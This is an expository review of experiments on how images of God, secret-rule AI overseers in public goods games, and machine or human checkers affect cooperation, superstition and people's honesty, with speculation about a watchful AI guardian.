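*Friends in high places* (2013), by the psychologist Kathryn Johnson and colleagues, compared Christians who saw God as benevolent (helping, forgiving and protecting) with those who saw God as authoritarian (controlling, commanding and punishing). Seeing God as benevolent was associated with volunteering and with willingness to help people of other religions, while seeing God as authoritarian was associated with aggression.

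The team also ran an experiment. Among non-Catholic Christians, reminders of a benevolent God made people more willing to forgive. Reminders of an authoritarian God made them more aggressive, less forgiving, and less willing to save water, volunteer or help members of other religions. Most of these differences came from the harmful effects of the authoritarian reminders. Apart from forgiveness, the experiment gives no clear evidence that the benevolent reminders did any good.

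Johnson (2012), in *From Beliefs to Virtuous Behaviors*, examined why benevolent and authoritarian images of God might affect volunteering differently. In a survey of 425 Christian students, those who saw God as benevolent tended to see themselves as helpful people and to feel responsible for helping even when others did not. These attitudes went with wanting to volunteer for its own sake. Students who saw God as authoritarian felt a religious duty to help, which went with volunteering for a reward or to avoid criticism. But they also felt less responsible for helping and were less inclined to see themselves as helpful. The two tendencies cancelled out, so an authoritarian image of God had no overall link with plans to volunteer.

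Johnson suggests that people who believe in a system of rewards and punishments may decide that someone in trouble doesn't deserve help. If so, an AI with a reputation for perfect justice could make people less kind. Someone whose neighbour has lost their savings might assume that the AI had a good reason for letting it happen. The survey doesn't establish this, because Johnson dropped the questions about whether people get what they deserve from the final model.

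### Reverence

People may respond to gods out of admiration as well as fear. Lenfesty and Morgan (2019), in *By Reverence, Not Fear*, argue that people respond to gods in the two ways that they respond to powerful humans. They obey a dominant person because that person can hurt them, and only as far as that person can check. They copy a prestigious person, who has a valued skill and is usually generous with it, because they want to be like that person, and they still want this when the person is absent. An admired god could therefore spread generosity without threatening anyone, and might not need to watch people closely.

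Lenfesty and Morgan also argue from physiology that fear prepares the body to fight, flee or freeze, which may stop someone from stealing but won't get them to sit with a sick stranger. They rely on polyvagal theory, a theory of the nervous system that is controversial among physiologists, but the argument about imitation doesn't depend on it.

Their main historical example is the early Christians, who nursed the sick during two great epidemics in the Roman Empire in the second and third centuries. Bishop Dionysius of Alexandria wrote that many Christians died after catching the disease from people they cared for, while pagans pushed the sick away. As a bishop, Dionysius had reason to praise Christians, so the emperor Julian, who wanted to revive paganism, is a more convincing witness. In 362 he complained that Christians supported "not only their own poor but ours as well", and told his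 high priest to shame or persuade the other priests into similar charity, or dismiss them.

Julian's letter is good evidence that Christians helped strangers, but it offers little evidence of why. Lenfesty and Morgan find few signs that fear of God drove the nursing, since Christians regarded the epidemics as a test of faith rather than a punishment. Yet in the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus threatens eternal fire for those who fail to visit the sick and promises eternal life to those who visit them. The nurses may have admired Jesus, hoped for heaven and feared hell at the same time.

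People might well admire an AI for its skill, and one that cured diseases would have plenty of prestige. But they may be less likely to imitate its generosity. Lenfesty and Morgan note that people commit more strongly to a belief when those who preach it make sacrifices for it, as the martyrs did. An AI that gives away food it has no use for makes no visible sacrifice. People could be grateful or even devoted to it without concluding that they should give away their own food.

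### Rewards

A kind watcher can also offer rewards, which, unlike forgiveness, people have to earn. Saleam and Moustafa describe an experiment by Harrell in which people gave more in a dictator game after seeing words about reward than after seeing neutral words such as "temple" and "ocean". This was true of both religious reward words, such as "heaven" and "salvation", and secular ones, such as "applause". People in a preliminary study had rated all the words as equally positive, so a better mood probably doesn't explain the difference.

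Saleam and Moustafa could find only this one study that directly supported the idea of divine reward, and it had fewer than 160 participants. It also used the kind of faint reminder that later failed in much larger experiments. They add that nobody had yet compared reminders of divine reward and divine punishment in the same experiment. An AI could pay its rewards promptly and in cash, so its influence would depend more on ordinary incentives than on the effect of such reminders.

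### Holding back and helping

The two sets of results initially seem compatible, because people may have different motives for not stealing and for volunteering. A harsh god could prevent theft while a kind one encourages volunteering. Lenfesty and Morgan make this distinction, and Johnson's account of volunteering relies on it too. It would also explain why a forgiving God looks harmful in the work of DeBono and colleagues, who measured theft and cheating, and beneficial in *Friends in high places*, which measured forgiveness and help.

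Some results don't fit. In an experiment by Yilmaz and Bahçekapili, which Saleam and Moustafa also describe, people read passages from the Qur'an about either divine punishment or God's mercy. Those who read about punishment said they were more willing to help others. The Christians who were reminded of an authoritarian God responded in the opposite way, although both experiments asked about helping. And in the coin games, believers in watchful, punishing gods gave slightly more in the dictator game, where keeping everything breaks no rule.

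How people respond to a punishing or forgiving god may depend on whether they think the god requires the act. Giving to the poor is a formal duty in Islam, so a Muslim reading about punishment might think of charity as something God will check. Few Christians believe that God will punish them for using too much water or for not volunteering at a secular organisation. On this view, fear supports whatever the watcher is known to demand, whether restraint or giving, and kindness matters more for optional acts. Johnson's survey is consistent with this, since students who saw God as authoritarian did feel a religious duty to help. But this explanation was formed after the results were known, and the experiments differ in many other ways. A proper test would give the same people chances both to cheat and to help, with some of the help required and some optional.

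For a forgiving AI, the prediction about compliance is the firmer one. If people learn that an AI almost always lets offenders off, it should deter them less than one that punishes. People who find lost wallets would keep more of them than under a punishing AI, and possibly more than if they had never thought about the AI, since Christians who wrote about a forgiving God stole more than those who wrote about something neutral. The evidence for this prediction is weak to moderate. The experiments randomly assigned people to think about forgiveness, which is a strength, but they tested Christians and relied on essays. An AI's leniency would also be on record, so people who had seen it pardon many thieves would have better grounds for expecting a pardon than religious believers do.

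The prediction that a forgiving AI would make people more helpful is weaker. It rests on surveys that may only show that helpful people prefer a kind God, and on an experiment in which kind reminders clearly increased only forgiveness. The experiment's results for harsh reminders are more informative, and suggest that an AI people see mainly as a punisher could make them more aggressive and less generous towards one another, even while it kept them from stealing. None of these studies measured how people felt about the watcher itself, so they don't show whether people would resent it.

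### A watcher that cares and punishes

Shariff and Norenzayan subtracted ratings of God's kindness from ratings of God's harshness, which hides the belief, held by many people, that God is both kind and harsh. A god rated 7 on both "loving" and "punishing" gets the same score as a god rated 1 on both, although the first is deeply involved with people and the second is nearly indifferent to them. According to a project description from the John Templeton Foundation, nearly all religious traditions describe God as both benevolent and authoritarian.

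Believers may not see divine punishment and benevolence as opposites. When Johnson was choosing Bible verses for an experiment, 212 Christian students classified them as authoritarian, benevolent or neither. The authoritarian set included verses in which God rains burning sulfur on Sodom and Gomorrah and punishes people "with everlasting destruction". On average, 69 percent of the students called these verses authoritarian and about 18 percent chose neither, so roughly one in eight apparently found them benevolent.

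In Johnson's survey, students who saw God as authoritarian felt a moral obligation to help others, whether or not they also saw God as especially kind. Those who rated God low on both traits felt the least obligation. This might suggest that a caring watcher can also be strict without weakening people's sense of duty. Johnson warns against relying on this result because it came from searching through many combinations without predicting it in advance. People who feel obliged to help also may not actually do so.

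Outside religion, employers sometimes present monitoring software as a way to help staff improve, a modest version of the same combination. The studies of gods support only a guess about an AI that both cares about people and punishes them. It should deter theft about as well as any other reliable punisher, because someone tempted to steal expects the same fine either way. Its care would have to matter afterwards, by affecting whether that person thinks the fine was fair. The studies that compare kinds of god don't test this, because they end before anyone is punished.

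## A laboratory game with an AI in the role of a god

In *God Games*, the economists Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone (2017) took a public goods game and added a computer that rewarded or penalised each group after each of 20 rounds. Some players had reason to think an artificial intelligence sent the penalties. Earlier experiments on religion and cooperation had relied on beliefs that people already held. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone wanted to see whether something like belief in a god would form in the laboratory.

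### Sixteen, ten or twenty-two tokens

Four anonymous players each receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it, so it is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the giver.

If all four players give everything, the pot holds 40 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 40 = 16. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 10. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot holds 30 and pays 12 to each player. The three givers end with 12, and the free-rider, who also kept 10, ends with 22.

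A player earned 6 more tokens by keeping all 10 than by giving all 10, whatever the other players did. Each token was worth 5 cents, so keeping them all earned an extra 30 cents a round.

The computer then either added 5 tokens to the earnings of everyone in the group or subtracted 5. After a reward, the free-rider has 27 tokens, but would have had 21 by giving like the other three. After a penalty, the free-rider has 17 tokens instead of 11. Free-riding still earns 6 more tokens in both cases, so a player who only wants money should ignore the adjustments if they don't depend on what people give.

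Even a player who suspects that the AI rewards generosity has little selfish reason to give. Suppose the AI always penalises a group that gives nothing and always rewards one that gives everything, and that the chance of a reward rises steadily in between. One player controls a quarter of the pot, so giving all 10 tokens improves that player's expected adjustment by a quarter of the 10-token gap between penalty and reward, or 2.5 tokens, but giving costs 6. Giving could serve the player's own interest only if the AI had a sharper rule, such as penalising any group that contains a free-rider.

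### Three versions of the game

Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone ran three versions, each with 64 students at an American university. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds. Players saw the total in their group's pot after each round but not who had given what.

One version of the game had no adjustments. In another, the researchers told players that an "Artificial Intelligence" would choose the adjustment through complex calculations that took account of their own contributions, their group's and the other groups'. This was only technically true, because the formula gave contributions so little weight that rewards and penalties were about equally likely whatever anyone did. In the third version, the researchers told players that a random number would decide, with even odds.

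They also ran all three versions with new players who could chat. The table gives the average number of tokens in the pot, out of a possible 40, from the 2017 working paper.

| Version of the game (2017 working paper) | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.99 | 35.44 |
| Adjustment by the AI | 16.94 | 31.35 |
| Adjustment by an openly random device | 16.50 | 37.94 |

### The trouble with the third number

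The first two numbers in the "without chat" column show that contributions were 54 percent higher with the AI overseer than without it. On those numbers alone, the experiment would look like a success for the AI. With the AI, giving also hardly fell after the first few rounds, while in the ordinary game it fell almost to nothing by the final rounds, as it usually does.

However, the random device, which neither watched nor judged anyone, had nearly the same effect. Both groups of players experienced unexplained gains and losses, but only those with the AI also had a watcher. Since the gains and losses were enough to produce almost the whole increase, being watched need not have produced any of it. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone had predicted that the random device would make no difference, and they write that the result surprised everyone they consulted.

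Players gave about 0.11 tokens more per round with the AI than with the random device, a difference close to zero. Given the reported uncertainty, though, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 token less to 1.2 tokens more. Since the whole increase over the ordinary game was only about 1.5 tokens per player, the comparison can't rule out a fairly important effect of being watched.

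Learning from rewards cannot explain the increase either, because it appeared in the first round, before the computer had adjusted anything. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone tentatively proposed a "common enemy" effect, in which players unite because an outsider is interfering with them all. Some of the chat fits this. After a run of penalties from the random device, one player complained that "THEY DID US DIRTY", as though someone had chosen the penalties.

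Their follow-up makes the common-enemy explanation less convincing. In *From shocks to solidarity and superstition*, Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone (2024) described the same group-wide adjustments to players in four ways, from telling them nothing useful to telling them the exact odds. Under each description, contributions were about 50 percent higher than in the ordinary game. In a further version, the computer drew a separate random adjustment for every player, and contributions rose by nearly 100 percent. If a shared enemy united people, shocks that hit everyone together should have raised contributions most. The researchers now describe a broader impulse towards solidarity in the face of outside risk, which people then justify to themselves with superstition.

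Other laboratories offer partial support. Vesely and Wengström (2017) found that both shared and individual risk prevented the usual decline in cooperation, which they attribute to social norms or the pleasure of giving. The *God Games* working paper also cites an experiment as agreeing with its own result. In that experiment, not knowing how much the pot was really worth seemed to make players more cooperative. Butera, Grossman and colleagues (2020), in *A New Mechanism to Alleviate the Crises of Confidence in Science*, later repeated the experiment in France, the United States and Australia. Two of the three repeats showed a positive effect when the pot was worth little, but the overall effect did not replicate. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) found that the threat of severe adverse events did not affect cooperation in public goods games.

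These experiments didn't add risk in the way *God Games* did, so they don't refute it. An adjustment that doesn't change the pot's value may well affect people differently from uncertainty about that value. Still, the evidence for a large and reliable increase comes mostly from one pair of researchers.

### What the AI did change

Players gave about the same amounts with the AI as with the random device, but they reacted differently to penalties and rewards. With the AI, they repeated their previous contribution exactly after 30 percent of penalties and 46 percent of rewards, a difference of 16 percentage points. With the random device, the difference was only about 8 points.

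Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone see two kinds of superstition here. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons fed at random times tended to repeat whatever they had been doing when the food came. People may do the same without thinking, even when they know that a reward is random. The extra repetition with the AI looks more like a conscious guess. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski reported that Trobriand Islanders used no magic when fishing in their safe lagoon but a great deal when fishing on the dangerous open sea. Playing with an AI whose rule is undisclosed is more like fishing on the open sea.

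If an AI paid a bonus to everyone on a street the day after someone there returned a lost wallet, that person might keep returning wallets. They might equally conclude that the AI was rewarding the route they had taken to work.

After the game, the researchers asked players whether they had noticed a pattern in the AI's adjustments. A quarter said yes. Just over half of them thought the AI rewarded groups for giving a lot, others reported streaks, and nobody thought it rewarded groups for giving little. Players had no evidence for any of this, so the belief that the AI favoured generosity must have come from the players themselves. This fits the finding at the fifteen field sites that people believe even minor local spirits care about morality.

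But only about one in eight of the AI's players held that belief. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone suspect the true share was higher, because players who said yes then had to describe the pattern. The questionnaire asked everyone else to type "no pattern", though, so saying no saved little effort. Players also answered after the last round, when some may have been looking for a reason for what they had already done.

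*God games* (Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone, 2023), the published version of the paper, has the same main finding. It compares three descriptions of the computer, which it likens to monotheism, atheism and agnosticism. Under all three, players contributed much more than in the ordinary game and formed superstitions. The superstitions were strongest under the monotheistic description and weakest under the atheistic one. The description therefore seems to affect what people believe about an overseer more than how much they give.

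People readily find sense in a machine's output. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), users tried a system that was presented as AI but responded at random to the words they wrote. Nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate.

### Paying the overseer

People who believe that an overseer rewards good conduct can try to earn its favour by treating others well or by giving the overseer something. The players in *God Games* could only do the first. In *The Cult of Theoi*, Frijters and Barón (2010) let Australian students do both.

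The students first earned units of a good in a public goods game. Then "Theoi" (Greek for "gods"), which the researchers introduced as "the market maker", decided how much money each unit was worth. Before learning the price, students could give Theoi any number of their units. The researchers said only that nobody knew how Theoi decided. The price was in fact random, and gifts had no effect on it.

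The 56 students in the main version gave away about 30 percent of their units over 20 rounds, and still gave 27 percent in the last five. Other students, who faced a fixed price, gave 7 percent in the last five rounds, so most of the giving depended on uncertainty about the price. When the researchers called the source of the price "the weather", students gave 19 percent. A humanlike name apparently made people more willing to bargain with the source.

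These gifts did not benefit the other players. Students who could give to Theoi did not put statistically significantly more into the shared pot than students who faced the same random prices without that option. So people may work hard to please an overseer without becoming kinder to one another. For example, someone who has kept a lost wallet might try to make up for it by being polite to the AI instead of returning the wallet.

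Students gave less, about 18 percent in the last five rounds, when they could see one another's gifts and prices. The drop was smaller than one might expect, since by then they had seen around 250 examples of gifts that brought no benefit. A few students studied the figures closely, but most only glanced at them.

### Magic numbers

In *God Games*, some groups could exchange typed messages for two minutes before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone expected the AI's groups to give more than groups with no adjustments and about as much as groups with the random device, but the AI's groups gave the least. In the 2017 paper, groups with the random device gave 95 percent of the maximum and groups with the AI gave 78 percent. Groups with no adjustments gave 87 percent according to the paper's text, or 89 percent based on the mean in its table. The AI's groups gave less than those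 with the random device in all 20 rounds.

In the groups without an AI, players usually worked out that they would all earn the most if everyone gave all 10 tokens, and they promised to do so. One group with the random device kept giving 10 through a run of penalties, because its members knew that nothing they did could have caused them. With the AI, any penalty might be a judgement on what the group had just done, so a group that gave 10 each and lost 5 tokens had reason to wonder whether giving 10 was wrong.

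Chat also made such theories easier to test, because the four players could agree to give the same amount and see what happened. Without chat, they could hardly ever do this on purpose, so they couldn't find out whether the AI rewarded contributions of seven, for example. One group tried 9.5 tokens each and received several rewards, for which the player who had suggested the number seemed to take credit ("wow i'm smart"). The group largely kept to 9.5 for the rest of the game despite later penalties.

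This mistake cost little, since each player earns 15.7 tokens before the adjustment when everyone gives 9.5, compared with 16 when everyone gives 10. Other groups lost more tokens through their mistakes. In an extra version with five possible adjustments, one group tried several amounts and gave up on 10 after giving it for one round brought a penalty. One member remarked that the adjustments seemed completely random, but the group still settled on 7 for the last five rounds. At 7 each, a player earns 14.2 tokens.

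Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, and Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone acknowledge that they might be seeing patterns of their own in the transcripts. So they counted how often groups mentioned numbers other than 10. Groups with the AI did so more often than groups with the random device, but with only 12 groups of each kind, the difference fell short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.08). The difference in contributions is better supported, and the 2023 version also reports that chat led to "counterproductive quests for winning numbers" under the monotheistic description. However, the median pot with the AI and chat was 38.75, so a minority of much smaller pots must have pulled the average down.

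Letting players chat raised the average pot by more than 24 tokens in the ordinary game, while adding the AI without chat raised it by 6. Players who could talk to each other did not need an overseer to cooperate, and adding one made them cooperate somewhat less. This is a reason to doubt that an inscrutable AI would improve a community that already manages its own affairs.

### Beliefs handed to new players

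A superstition about an overseer can be beneficial, since players who wrongly believe that the AI rewards generosity will leave their group richer. Hajikhameneh (2026), in *When Superstition Outperforms Truth*, studied what happens when such beliefs spread. In this experiment, 448 students played a public goods game with random adjustments that the instructions described ambiguously, and one generation of players passed its beliefs to the next.

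Many players came to think that generosity brought rewards. New players who received and adopted this belief cooperated more than players with accurate beliefs. They were also more willing to make a voluntary sacrifice, and their groups reached the highest contributions in the experiment.

An earlier experiment, *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2010), helps explain how a sacrifice could have that effect. Players could show that they would accept a lower return on the tokens they kept for themselves. The lower return costs little to someone who plans to put everything in the pot, but a lot to someone who plans to free-ride. Players who accepted it could therefore find one another, which reduced free-riding. Religions that demand strict diets or long hours of worship may screen their members in the same way.

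The 2026 result may not show that the false belief itself caused the cooperation. Some of the benefit may come from encouragement, since *Breeding Cooperation* found that cooperative advice from earlier players raised contributions in a similar game. Generous people may also be more willing than others to believe that generosity benefits the giver.

If the belief does matter, the makers of a benevolent AI might get more cooperation by letting people believe that it rewards every kindness than by telling them what it really does. But while believers can rarely check whether a god rewards them, people could compare their records with the AI's payments. If they found that returning wallets had never earned anyone a bonus, they might stop trusting the AI about other things too.

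### From a 25-cent penalty to an AI guardian

Players in *God Games* had reason to think the AI took account of their conduct and acted on it, which is one important feature of a moralizing god. But nobody told them what it wanted, or that it cared about them. They had to supply the morality themselves, and most apparently didn't. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone write that they looked for "religion" and "instead found 'magic,'" meaning that players tried to operate the AI like a machine rather than earn its approval.

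A real guardian with good intentions could announce that it wants lost wallets returned, so people would have no need to hunt for lucky numbers. In the coin games, players divided money more evenly when there was a clear rule. Hajikhameneh and Iannaccone chose not to program an AI that consistently rewarded cooperation, because that would have removed the uncertainty they think religion depends on. Their experiment is therefore a much better guide to an AI that keeps its standards secret than to one that publishes them.

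The AI also rewarded or penalised whole groups. A free-rider could bring a penalty on three generous people, as when a god in a story sends a drought to punish a few sinners, or could share a reward the others had earned. An AI that can identify the person who kept a wallet would presumably fine only that person. This would give people a much stronger selfish reason to comply and less reason to blame their neighbours. Hidden standards raise a different problem when a machine checks one person's claims, because that person can gain by guessing what the machine will miss.

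The small stakes probably limit what the experiment can show about superstition less than what it can show about obedience. A penalty cost only 25 cents. Someone who could lose a job or a home might think harder about how an AI makes its decisions, but might also become more superstitious, since the fishermen Malinowski studied turned to magic where the danger was greatest. The experiment provides almost no evidence about obedience, because the players had no command to obey and could lose very little.

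The researchers also did not ask players whether they felt watched. A student in 2017 may have taken "Artificial Intelligence" to mean a complicated formula. People who now talk to chatbots every day might imagine something more like a mind, though the label alone may still have little effect. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed almost as much in groups labelled as including an AI as in groups labelled as human. However, that AI was a fellow player. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that an AI's effect on cooperation depends partly on its position in the group.

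The experiment weakly supports the prediction that telling people an AI sees their contributions will add little to the effect of rewards and penalties on compliance. It offers somewhat better support for a prediction about superstition, because players' choices, messages and answers to questions all provide evidence for it. If an AI's standards are secret, some people will assume that it wants them to be good, others will invent rituals, and groups that discuss their experiences may convince themselves that the rituals work.

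Resentment is harder to predict from these games because each session was short and everyone went home with money. Players still grumbled about penalties. They also complained about the random device, so people may get angry at a machine's penalties even when they know it isn't judging them.

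## Cheating when a machine checks the answers

Players in *God Games* faced an AI whose rule was secret, but they could not lie to it, because the computer recorded every token they gave. Outside the laboratory, authorities often have to ask people what they earned, or how much cash was in a wallet they found. Someone who finds a wallet containing €90 could hand it in with €30 and say that was all. An AI that saw everything would not need to ask, but one that saw only part of people's lives would, and people could lie to it.

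### Ten coin tosses over Skype

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested whether people lie more readily to a machine than to a person when nobody can catch them. In their main experiment, 468 students in Zurich each tossed a coin ten times, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for every success they reported. Some reported to an experimenter in a Skype voice call and others in a typed chat. The rest used an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

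As in the coin games, only a group's results can show how much students lied. Honest students should report success on about half their tosses. If students report every real success and also report a share *m* of their failures as successes, the share of successes they report is *p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1. A group that reports 62 percent successes has misreported about 24 percent of its failures.

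Students misreported 7.6 percent of failures in voice calls with a person and 11.8 percent in typed chats with a person. They misreported 20.2 percent to the recorded voice and 23.4 percent on the form. A humanlike voice did little to reduce cheating when students were not communicating with a person.

The researchers' explanation is social image, people's concern about what others think of them. If this is right, people should avoid telling a person anything that sounds too good to be true. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4 percent claimed eight or more successes, compared with 20.9 percent of those who reported to a machine. If everyone had been honest, the expected share would have been 5.5 percent. Claims of six or seven successes, which are more believable, were about equally common in both groups.

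In every version, the experimenters knew the students' names and paid them according to what they reported. Students who used the form must have known that a human would eventually learn their score, yet they lied about three times as much as those who said it aloud to someone. So knowing that an AI's owners can read its records later may not be enough to make people feel ashamed.

In a second experiment, people could choose between the call and the form. They split almost evenly, but people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had claimed in an earlier round. Dishonest people apparently expected lying to a machine to be easier.

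Biener and Waeber (2024) also found that people reported a private random draw more honestly to a human than to a chatbot. Signs that the other party could think and act for itself made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots. But people were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a human. That conflicts with the Zurich result and suggests that the absence of a person may not fully explain why people were less honest with the chatbot.

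If social image matters this much, a god has an advantage over a machine in deterring cheating. Believers usually think of God as someone who can be disappointed in them, and Gervais and Norenzayan found that thoughts of God make believers more conscious of how they appear to others. People who don't believe a machine can think may not care about its opinion of them. Hito, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that consumers generally resist AI involvement in moral decisions because they think moral agency requires uniquely human traits.

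### When lies can be caught

The Zurich students ran no risk, whereas a watchful AI could catch people and punish them. Protte and Mir Djawadi added this risk in an experiment with 170 students in Paderborn, Germany (*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, 2025). Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported its number on a computer. One student in each session then won €15 times the number they had reported, subject to a check.

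The students did not know that 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2. Every student drew a 2 except one, who drew a 1 and reported it truthfully. The researchers could therefore identify every liar, which the Zurich team could not do.

Suppose the winner drew a 2 and reported a 6. The check worked as follows:

1. Someone draws a number from 1 to 10. If it is no higher than the reported number, the card is checked. For a reported 6, the probability is 0.6.
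2. If the card shows that the winner lied, someone draws a number from 1 up to the reported number. The winner is penalized if this number is higher than the one on the card. Here 3, 4, 5 and 6 bring a penalty, so the probability is 4/6.
3. The overall probability of a penalty is 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.4.
4. A penalized winner receives €7.50 times the number on the card, in this case €15. A liar who escapes the penalty receives the full €90.

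The lie is worth 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60 on average, compared with €30 for telling the truth.

Under these rules, the probability of a penalty rises by 10 percentage points for each point a player adds to the number drawn. Someone who drew a 2 would make €42 on average by reporting a 3, €51 with a 4, €57 with a 5 and €60 with a 6. Reporting a 6 instead of a 5 adds only €3 on average but raises the risk of a penalty from 30 to 40 percent. A cautious liar who knew the rules had good reason to stop at 4 or 5.

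The experiment had four groups. In two, students knew these rules. An experimenter drew numbered balls in one of these groups, and a computer program ran the same lottery in the other. In the remaining two, students knew only that a human, in one group, or a machine, in the other, would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize. The odds were the same in all four groups.

| Who checked, and whether students knew the rules | Students | Told the truth | Lied, but reported less than 6 | Reported 6 |
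|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules disclosed | 48 | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine, rules disclosed | 41 | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.8% |
| Human, rules undisclosed | 43 | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine, rules undisclosed | 38 | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

When students knew the rules, whether a human or a machine did the checking made no detectable difference. When they didn't, 47.4 percent of those checked by a machine told the biggest possible lie, compared with 20.9 percent of those checked by a human. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly among the four groups. Hiding the rules seems to have affected the size of the lies told to a machine more than the number of liars.

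### Why not knowing the odds could lead to bigger lies

Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people who don't know the odds either tell the truth or claim the maximum. Suppose a student who drew a 2 assumes that every lie, large or small, is equally likely to bring the same penalty. Reporting a 3 is then as risky as reporting a 6 but pays half as much, so a student who lies should claim the maximum. If the penalty leaves them with €15, reporting a 6 pays more on average than honesty unless the chance of a penalty is above 80 percent. In the last group, 34 of the 38 students either told the truth or claimed the maximum.

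The same reasoning applies to a human checker with undisclosed rules. Students who lied in that group told bigger lies than those who knew the human's rules, but far fewer of them reported a 6 than in the machine group. Social image could explain this, since a 6 is the most suspicious number to report to a person, just as eight successful coin tosses sounded suspicious in Zurich.

It is unclear why students treated the human and the machine alike when they knew the rules. Perhaps knowing the odds made the decision a gamble, so students thought about money rather than the person across the table. The researchers mention another possibility, that opposing concerns cancelled out. Some students might have lied less to a human to protect their image, while others might have lied more because they expected a human to make mistakes.

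Between 83 and 91 percent of the students in each group said that humans were more prone to error than machines, and at least 93 percent said that humans had more discretion. Liars also told bigger lies when they faced the kind of checker they considered more error-prone, so we would expect them to have told their biggest lies to the human.

The groups were small. The figures of 47.4 and 20.9 percent represent 18 and 9 students, and a rough calculation suggests the true gap could be from about 6 to 46 percentage points. The researchers' main test compared the size of lies among liars only, 22 who lied to the machine and 17 who lied to the human, and the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.044). Each of the two groups with undisclosed rules also took part in just two sessions, so something unusual about one session could have influenced the result.

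When the rules were disclosed, almost the same share of students lied to the human and to the machine, but this finding is equally uncertain. With groups of this size, the true shares could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The published version, *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025), adds that a human still looked at the card in the machine groups, so students who cared about their image had some reason to worry there too.

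The disclosed rules also showed students that lying paid. If an AI caught and penalized every lie, a student who drew a 2 and lied would get €15 instead of €30, and disclosing that rule should deter nearly everyone who cares about money. The experiment is therefore much more informative about checkers that miss some lies than about one that catches them all.

### Robots that comment on luck

A watcher that cannot punish people may still affect them if it shows it has noticed what they are doing. In *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot*, Petisca, Leite and colleagues (2022) asked 123 people in Sweden to guess whether the top or the bottom of a virtual die would show the higher number. Players kept each guess in their heads and reported it only after seeing the die, so they could always claim to have been right. They threw the die 48 times, and a high total earned them a second cinema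 ticket.

Some people played alone, and others played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot that spoke after the 12th, 24th and 36th throws. With one group, Pepper made only small talk, such as "This is a fun game." With another, it tracked scores and made a pointed remark, such as "That is an unusual amount of luck," if a player's score for a round was one that an honest player would reach only about 5 percent of the time.

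The researchers compared the last 12 throws, when players had heard all three remarks. People who played alone claimed to have guessed right 76 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent beside the robot that made small talk and 60 percent beside the one that tracked scores. The three groups misreported about 52, 44 and 20 percent of their wrong guesses, respectively, by the formula from the coin tosses.

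People clearly cheated less beside the robot that tracked scores than they did alone. The difference in cheating between the two robots fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), so the experiment does not firmly establish that the robot's awareness, rather than just the company of a talking robot, made people more honest.

One of the remarks was "Do not be a cheater." The researchers favour the explanation that it reminded people of their own standards, but people may instead have cheated less because they cared what a robot thought of them. The remark came just after a suspicious score, whereas reminders of God in experiments are not prompted by what a person has just done.

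The robot could also accuse honest players. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each of three rounds, about one honest player in seven would hear at least one pointed remark. The questionnaire had no question about whether anyone resented the remarks.

An avatar (a computer-generated figure) had a less clear effect in a virtual pub. In *(Not) alone in the world* (Mol, van der Heijden and Potters, 2020), 118 people played 30 rounds on a slot machine with two slots. Before each round, players chose in their heads which slot would count, and they reported their choice after seeing both numbers. Honest players would get the higher number about half the time.

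Players claimed the higher number 66 percent of the time when an avatar stood close and stared at them, 71 percent with no avatar, and 74 percent when the avatar sat in a corner looking at his phone. Only the difference between the staring avatar and the one looking at his phone was statistically significant. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite this experiment as evidence that people cheat less in front of an attentive avatar than when alone, but it does not establish that.

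Mol and colleagues suggest that the presence of an uninterested person may ease people's worries about their reputation. If so, an AI known to ignore small offences could be worse than no AI. Someone who sees that it never reacts when people keep a few coins might conclude that nobody minds. But the numbers are too uncertain for this to be more than a suspicion.

Other experiments with robots give mixed results. Hoffman and colleagues (2015) found that people cheated less with a robot in the room than alone, and about as little as with a human there, although they felt less guilty about cheating in front of the robot. Petisca and colleagues describe another experiment in which people stole as many snacks from a table watched by a robot as from an unattended one, but fewer when a human was watching. The table was in a public place where people could see others take snacks without consequences.

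### Giving the machine what it seems to want

People can also mislead an AI without telling a checkable lie, by presenting themselves as the kind of person they think it prefers. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs or college. Applicants described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believed an AI rather than a human would assess them.

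In one study, 1,138 people described how they approach tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who expected no assessment rated their analytical thinking 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People thus adjusted their self-descriptions for both assessors, but more for the AI.

Other studies in the series show that these adjustments depend on what people think an AI values. The researchers asked some participants to write down one reason an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Those participants then ranked their analytical traits lower than people assessed by a human did. Telling applicants that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision reduced the effect without removing it.

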